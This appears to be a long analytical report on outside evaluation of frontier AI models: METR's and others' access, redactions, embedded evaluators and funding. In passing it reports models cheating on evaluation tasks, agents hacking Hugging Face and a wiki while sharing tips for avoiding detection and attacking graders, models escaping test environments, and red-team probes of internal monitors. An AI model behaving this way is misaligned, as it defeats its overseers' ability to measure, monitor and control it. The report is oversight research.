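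None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the work without it. Counting it as success gives credit for something the task was not meant to test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The standard rule had worked for o3, which cheated much less.

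Deeper access to the model would not have solved this problem. The raw chain of thought can help an evaluator recognize cheating, but it can't show whether the model would have succeeded honestly. To find that out, METR would have to close the loopholes in its tasks and run them again. It might also have to rewrite its prompts, since it believes their wording can affect how often a model cheats. This takes skilled labor and time.

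METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so an outside check on OpenAI's view of its model had to rely partly on OpenAI's own numbers.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported them. But if a later model seems better behaved, METR would want to know whether it has just become better at avoiding detection. METR says a traditional test before release can't answer this, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

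### Reviewing a company's own tests

An outside evaluator can also review the developer's tests instead of running new ones, which takes much less computing. OpenAI chose this approach when it tested how dangerous gpt-oss, its open-weight models, could become if someone deliberately fine-tuned them to cause harm. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that these experiments needed infrastructure and technical skill that are rare outside the major AI companies. OpenAI therefore had outsiders, including METR, critique its methods and results over several weeks. It changed its fine-tuning process in response to some of the comments and gave reasons for rejecting others.

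Reviewers of a company's own assessment can judge only the evidence that the company has produced and chosen to share. METR faced this limit in 2026 when it reviewed one section of a risk report by Anthropic. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

Anthropic had the model, plenty of computing power and a large technical staff, but most of its autonomy tests were saturated, meaning that Opus 4.6 scored too close to the top for the results to rule anything out. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

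METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults with this survey, including that its most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 and one who thought it was 45% would both have chosen it. METR treats the small number of respondents as a minor problem by comparison. This seems right, because even if 1,000 people had chosen that answer, their estimates could have been anywhere from 0% to just under 50%.

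Five of the 16 employees first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five never answered the question directly, so METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also noted that people may feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than in a survey, and that Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers suggested higher risk.

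The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read at the start that the survey was one of Anthropic's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR was also skeptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, because of its own trials with programmers.

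METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said the report did not provide enough evidence for this. METR based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating research. Anthropic could not have used the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model. METR also said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

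Anthropic argued that the automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably correct but did not investigate it in depth because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

Anthropic has continued to have difficulty with saturated tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's next report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research were saturated and that the company still rated the risk as low, but with less conviction.

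### The cost of keeping secrets

An evaluator that receives unreleased models becomes a target for thieves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the work of guarding against theft. METR sorts information into six levels of secrecy. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model can see what it writes. For each evaluation, METR makes a copy of its software that only those researchers can open. New employees practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews. These rules protect developers, but they mean fewer colleagues can check an evaluation for mistakes.

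Even with these precautions, METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026, which it described in an update that August. In March, a researcher put an AI-written app on a personal cloud server. A bug in the app silently switched off the login, and an attacker got in and obtained an AI agent's API key by asking the agent, which was running on the server, for it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits, roughly 15 times the reported cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

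METR was slow to notice partly because its own evaluations use so many tokens that heavy traffic looked normal. The developer had also given METR free credits, so there was no bill to alert it, and the key had no option for a spending limit.

In May, attackers systematically searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. METR had received a tip that the attackers might be looking for access to frontier models. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made some unpublished data accessible, including outputs from sensitive models that should not have been in that database. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes that the attackers did not discover it and that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident.

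After the tip, METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. It has since hired a head of security, bought more help from outside consultants and separated its public systems from its internal ones. METR can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A university group with a small grant probably couldn't, so a developer that wants this level of security will have few evaluators to choose from.

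Evaluators also have to contain the models they test. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its models, with safeguards reduced for testing, had gone beyond the intended boundaries of outside evaluators' hacking tests and reached the public internet. This happened in several tests, including one run by the UK AI Security Institute. Tests of models with reduced safeguards therefore need more secure environments.

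### Publishing with the developer's permission

Developers can usually see an outside evaluation before the public does. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require testers to get written approval before publishing their work. Under these terms, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential, including those of unreleased "versions and snapshots", so results from an early checkpoint might stay confidential even after the final model is on sale. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the results.

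METR has worked under three arrangements in 2026. The third was for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published in May.

| Publication | What the developer could do | What METR says happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | Review and approve the text; legally block conclusions that relied on non-public information | METR did not change its conclusions or tone |
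| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 report | Redact sensitive information; veto publication altogether | Anthropic made no redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report | Withdraw silently before approving the use of its information; redact or anonymize that information | Redactions removed some details that supported the main claims |

Companies had the least control over the final text of the Frontier Risk Report, since none had a right to approve it. But a company that disliked the process could have left without the public knowing it had taken part. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls that judgment subjective.

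METR writes that it depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the design of the project and smaller decisions along the way. It objected to relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions but says that the project was not designed to provide robust accountability. It gave a similar warning about the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, but the contract allowed OpenAI to do more.

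The lists of what evaluators received are probably the most reliable part of these reports, because the evaluator and the company both saw them before publication and either could have corrected an error. Omissions are harder to assess because readers can't see what an evaluator decided to leave out, and a company that refuses all access doesn't appear in any report. METR warns its staff against confirming that they lack access to something, because this lets others infer information by elimination.

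Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing its view that the risk report's evidence was inadequate, but did not. However, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, and its verdicts on GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol were also broadly reassuring. These four cases therefore don't show how a developer would use its right of approval if an evaluator concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

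## Case reports: evaluators embedded in AI companies

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it knew about the model's misbehavior inside OpenAI only because OpenAI had reported it. An embedded evaluator could look for such incidents directly. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. METR published a long assessment of Anthropic in November. OpenAI's program was still at an early stage in the first week of December.

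### The September 2026 promises

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the "grader" that scored their performance. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that researchers later found OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier incident. In that incident, agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips for avoiding detection.

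Anthropic had less severe incidents of its own. In September, one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

Amodei's essay appeared the same week, on September 12. He argued that AI companies should slow down, partly because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the internet. The first step of his plan was for every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

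Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Nolan reports that the company promised evaluators the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day.

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This promise is weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, since a company could keep it by hiring an auditor who works entirely off site. Axios reporter Zachary Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project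 optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

### Why a test of the final version comes too late

Most earlier outside tests took place shortly before release. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

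Apollo gives three reasons why testing the final version isn't enough. The first is that some of the worst harms could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release, so a test of the final version would come too late to prevent them. For example, a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend) might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor.

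The second reason is that the risk depends on the company as well as the model. An evaluator with access only to the model can't find out whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs, or what the staff do when it raises an alarm. The third reason is that models may recognize a test and behave differently. Records of a model's behavior during real work inside the company are less vulnerable to this problem.

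Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument. The first two reasons are still convincing, because they follow from when the tests happen and what the evaluator can see. But studying training doesn't replace testing the finished product. Embedded evaluators may learn a lot about how a model behaves as a coding agent inside OpenAI without learning how ChatGPT treats a teenager in distress.

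There was already some evidence that a short visit could find real problems. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also found several vulnerabilities. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have tested either system.

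### What each agreement allows

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organizations. The table compares these arrangements with Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture.

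| Evaluator | Team and time | Main task | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Assessing the risks of Anthropic's models and practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business | Testing models and safeguards | Stricter than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Finding out whether models covertly work against their developer | OpenAI can request redactions; special rules for what employees say |
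| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Looking for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests missed | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

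METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the broadest. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, less access and more limited rights to publish. It was also in early discussions with Hugging Face.

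At OpenAI, each assessor studies an agreed topic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its topic as whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. As Mowshowitz quotes the plan, Apollo will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
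4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If OpenAI's monitors would miss a model that was planning sabotage, a clean record of internal use shows very little. To check the claims, Apollo can see selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, and the behavior that monitors flagged. It can also run its own tests.

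METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can query versions of the model saved during the run and read records of what the model did and what the monitors detected. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI decides which run METR examines. The two have also provisionally agreed to another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

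Goodfire will analyze the internals of OpenAI's models. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access to a closed model, according to Charnock and colleagues, so this is an advance. But Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience.

These arrangements give evaluators little of what Peart and colleagues lacked when they tested crisis conversations. OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use. The materials it lists include source code, training data and monitoring systems, but not records of how the public uses ChatGPT.

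### Transluce's terms and the AEF-1 standard

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw chains of thought. They can also read a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues its models are safe.

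OpenAI has to approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

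The committee will receive the complete findings, but the public won't. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce can say whether this meaningfully affected its conclusions. A separate rule forbids Transluce to publish any results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that an internal-only model deceived its users and the released models did not, its public report could include only the results for the released models. This rule makes embedded access much less useful, because Apollo expects some of the worst risks to arise from internal use.

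Transluce will record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions for outside evaluations. A common format makes evaluations easier to compare. A disclosure standard can't make a company grant more access, but it can reveal when a company has refused a request for data. Readers need such details, including whether the developer chose the staff or paid for the work, to judge how far to trust a clean report.

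Apollo also considers the right to describe its own limits essential. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

The rules for conversations with employees are stricter. If an employee told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week (an invented example), Apollo could publish this only if it found independent proof, such as a gap in the logs, or if OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but couldn't publish what the employee said. This protects OpenAI from rumors, but makes it hard to publish anything that staff know and never wrote down.

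### Does OpenAI's program keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the program because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners and useful questions. But he says it does not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating to the Accord's weaker promise.

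Researchers made similar criticisms in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators have missed.

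OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

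Both sides could be right about the depth of access, since an assessor can see one training run in great detail and nothing else. But Altman pledged employee-like access, and Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to that. It plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details. That assessment will be a better test of whether the first phase was a step toward Altman's promise or a substitute for it.

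An evaluator who can look only where the company has agreed can check known concerns but may never discover new ones. For example, an evaluator might have learned of the German wiki incident from a casual conversation or a Slack channel, but would be unlikely to find it in a preselected set of test results.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the change was due to AI doing the research. This matters because if AI speeds up its own development, and each improvement speeds it up further, safety work may not keep pace.

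According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent just over eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. The work started a month before Amodei's pledge. It was equal to about two and a half full-time jobs, or roughly 28 person-weeks, and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff.

The team also saw data that outsiders had never seen. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a passage from the assessment that lists measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

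METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

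That interval doesn't include the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that with other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

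METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI accounts for about 0.8 of the extra year. METR also thought that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

The result surprised many people, including METR's own team, which according to Mowshowitz had not expected a substantial acceleration. With only public models, someone could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Adding unreleased internal models made that explanation much less plausible. This is good evidence that embedded access can change an evaluator's conclusion as well as confirm it.

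### The public and private risk reports

The same access let METR compare the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report. In the public version, published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

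METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement of "less than two" was accurate for its central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR could criticize the evidence but had much less internal data to compare it with.

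METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) with the assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the assessment alongside Anthropic's safety policy, writing that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

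These conclusions are compatible. A threshold meant to give early warning should be crossed while the risk is still low, or the warning comes too late. But it matters who decides when the threshold has been crossed, because a developer that reports itself just below its own threshold has an interest in the answer.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since competitors would value details of what makes research faster. The explanation also suits Anthropic, because readers can't tell whether a company redacted for safety or commercial reasons when both may lead it to remove the same paragraphs.

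METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

METR concluded that it had seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This may be its most worrying conclusion, because it concerns the future. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so other researchers can't check whether METR overlooked one.

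Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence makes the case for acceleration stronger than it appears in the public version. He may be right, but METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. Brinsa reports that most, but not all, of those who worked on the assessment judged that progress had roughly doubled. Because experts who saw the evidence disagreed about it, readers who cannot see it have particular reason to want more than the verdict.

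Deeper access has therefore had a mixed effect on what the public can check. METR based its review of Anthropic's February report largely on its own tests and public information, and Anthropic redacted nothing from the review. In November METR knew far more but could share a smaller proportion of it with readers. Readers who trust METR could learn a lot from the November assessment, but others have to rely mainly on the benchmark analysis, where the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9.

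The public can use the evidence that evaluators obtain through access only if somebody publishes it or lets a second team check it. When Anthropic gave METR access, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's analysis without the redacted data.

In October, before it published the assessment, METR proposed a way for developers to produce and share more public evidence. The proposal covers the causes of misbehavior inside a company, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is accelerating research. Another option is to show the complete evidence to a few people who don't work for the company. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a board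 committee, which is easier to arrange than a subpoena but keeps the findings within OpenAI's own governance.

NPR reports that the assessment, though redacted, raised concern about how close companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI without human help, and that some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation.

### Independence and money

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Its partners meet this standard to different degrees.

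METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free tokens. In the Anthropic assessment, it used the tokens mostly for data analysis. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and a workspace. Free computing is a small conflict of interest compared with a fee, because an evaluator can't pay its staff with it. Access is the larger problem, as METR found with its Frontier Risk Report, because even an unpaid evaluator needs to stay on good terms with developers to get it.

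Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but the possibility of another offer gives Goodfire a reason to avoid offending a potential buyer.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic writes that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over the next five years, an average of at least $200 million a year per company. By comparison, METR's recent funding commitments total about $71 million. The lowest price Brundage and colleagues give for a moderate-assurance audit is $1 million. At that price, Anthropic's share alone would pay for 200 audits a year.

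At that scale, money need not limit embedded evaluation, at least for a developer as rich as Anthropic. The investment could also ease the shortage of skilled evaluators. But evaluators whose growth depends on a developer's spending have more to lose from a damaging report than METR does. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so a finding that a leading model was unsafe could hurt its other work. The partnership may still produce good tests of models and safeguards that others can repeat. It is a weaker basis for judgments that readers must take on trust, particularly since Accenture has less freedom to publish than METR.

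Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Developers could, for example, pay into a shared fund that chooses and pays the evaluators. No single company could then punish a critical evaluator by withdrawing funding, though it could still withdraw access.

METR is unpaid, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the law holds accountants to a stricter standard, under which an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

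Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic published METR's terms. The terms include no veto, which answers part of the objection. In its November reports, METR disputed Anthropic's account of its own threshold and said that most of the best evidence was missing, which suggests that personal ties did not stop it from criticizing the company. But METR again agreed that the risk was low, so its independence has not yet faced the hardest test, a disagreement with Anthropic about the level of risk.

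The objection about authority still weakens Amodei's comparison with banks. A bank can't remove its supervisor after a bad report, because the supervisor's power comes from the law, whereas METR is inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Amodei has since proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A legal right of entry would protect evaluators from losing access after an unwelcome finding, but lawmakers would also have to decide who chooses and pays the evaluators and what the company may redact.

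## How much evaluation gets done: surveys, published records and legal requirements

Cost records and case reports only describe tests that someone carried out. To learn about tests that never happen, researchers can ask evaluators what obstacles they face, or count what developers and outsiders publish and look for gaps.

### What evaluators say limits them

In *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who build and test systems that generate text. They first interviewed 18 people from 12 organizations, then used themes from the interviews to write the survey, which 61 people completed. Of these, 31 were academics, 17 worked in industry, 10 did both, and 3 worked for governments or nonprofits. In one question, the researchers asked respondents to rank resources by how much each constrained their evaluations.

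| Resource | Share ranking it among their top three limits |
|---|---|
| Relevant datasets | 59% |
| Expert annotators | 50% |
| Ability to deploy the system | 42% |
| Cost of crowdsourced judgments | 37% |
| Relevant metrics | 36% |

Computing and engineering resources came last. The third item is close to a shortage of usage data, because a team that can't deploy its system can't see how people use it. Only 12% of academics said they tested with users of a deployed system, compared with 46% of other respondents.

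Respondents also skipped some tests because nobody expected them to be run. More than half of respondents (55%) ranked existing standards and practices among the top three influences on their choice of evaluation, and 90% of academics said one of their goals was to report results in a paper. Only 20% of all respondents systematically measured fairness problems beyond toxic language. One interviewee said reviewers cared only about how many benchmarks a model had been tested on.

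The survey is weak evidence about safety testing today. Zhou and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and social media, and they call their percentages only indicative. Even with a random sample of 61 people, the 59% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so neighboring items in the table could easily be in the wrong order. Respondents were also describing their own projects, so few would have complained that a developer had refused them access to a model. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and evaluators who now pay for long agent tests would probably rank computing higher.

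In September 2025, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 10 people from companies and nonprofits that develop models for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025). The interviews covered social impacts, including bias, privacy and effects on the environment. One person at a nonprofit blamed gaps in evaluation on a lack of research staff. Another, at a company, said that most of these topics had no meaningful tests and that designing new ones took an enormous amount of time.

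Other answers were unrelated to scarce resources. One company interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was not a priority and that the company downplayed it in the current political climate. Ten interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is, but they do show that a shortage of skilled evaluators at a rich company may be a choice, since the company could hire more if it wanted the tests.

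People who work on AI auditing outside the developers describe different problems. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites studies, including one by Ojewale and colleagues, which found that auditors lack shared standards, tools and legal protection. The UK government's 2025 roadmap for building a third-party AI assurance industry also lists skills and access to information as obstacles.

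### Taking part without control

Adan and colleagues argue that these lists of shortages omit a further problem, which is that an evaluator may have access, data and computing now but no say over whether they will remain available. The paper therefore distinguishes design authority, which is deciding what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the test depends on.

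Crossing the two gives four situations:

- An evaluator with neither contributes data or tasks to somebody else's test.
- One with only design authority can plan a test but needs others' resources to run or continue it. The African-language benchmark AfroBench is an example.
- One with only infrastructure authority runs tests that others designed.
- One with both can work independently, but often only on a small scale. Lelapa AI, a South African company, is in this group.

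Adan and colleagues applied this scheme to 12 African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. African teams often supplied data, language expertise and test questions, while institutions elsewhere kept control of the infrastructure and scoring rules. Projects with authority only over design achieved partial independence at most.

Computing costs are part of the reason. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power. Providers also charge in US dollars, so a fall in the local currency can raise the price of a test halfway through a project. The same amount of useful text costs more in languages with little training data.

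To check whether the pattern was specific to Africa, Adan and colleagues also looked at three joint tests by an international network of ten government AI institutes. Most members are from high-income countries, but the work was divided in a similar way. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute built tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. The published records don't show Kenya running any models. Adan and colleagues note that this doesn't prove Kenya couldn't have run them.

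The sample is small and includes only projects with enough public documentation to classify, so it can't show how common each situation is. Two of the 12 projects ran no models and instead reviewed other people's evaluations. Some classifications are also debatable. For example, the researchers count a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the grant period, but count a provider's free credits as only partly the evaluator's.

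The distinction is still useful for much richer evaluators. METR is well funded and chooses its own methods, but it can test an unreleased model only while the developer allows it. More money would help many of the African teams run their own tests, but it would not give METR a right of access to Anthropic.

### Access or capacity?

Developers and evaluators have disagreed about which shortage matters more. In a public online discussion in 2024, an Anthropic employee wrote that they knew of no outside organization that could then carry out a strong audit of the company. The employee thought Anthropic's lack of such an audit therefore didn't show a lack of ambition. They added that Anthropic had committed to seeking outside experts' comments on its safety reports and was funding new evaluators.

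A METR representative conceded that METR was short of capacity and couldn't promise thorough evaluations of every leading developer at short notice. But the representative thought developers' willingness to share access and information was the larger bottleneck, particularly for work that takes few people. Such work includes reviewing a developer's safety policy or test plan, going through a checklist of good practice, or placing one observer inside the company. If METR ever had to skip an evaluation for lack of staff, it would expect to say publicly that the developer was not at fault.

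Each side had an interest in its answer, since one was defending an employer and the other wanted access. They were also discussing different amounts of work. There may be too few people to fully audit every leading company but plenty to do a smaller review that no company has agreed to.

METR's work inside Anthropic in 2026 supports its view of the smaller jobs, since a few people produced useful findings once the company gave them access. The employee's doubt is more persuasive for full audits, because Anthropic and Accenture would probably not plan to invest so heavily in evaluation capacity if enough of it already existed.

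Developers can also run short of people. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone at the company has to set up secure access, supervise the visitors and answer their questions. Staff with the right experience may be too busy, or the company may have none. They suggest appointing one person as a liaison, as companies do for outside assessments in other industries, and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. A company may therefore refuse access because it lacks capacity, though one with billions of dollars can pay to fix that.

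### What developers and outsiders publish

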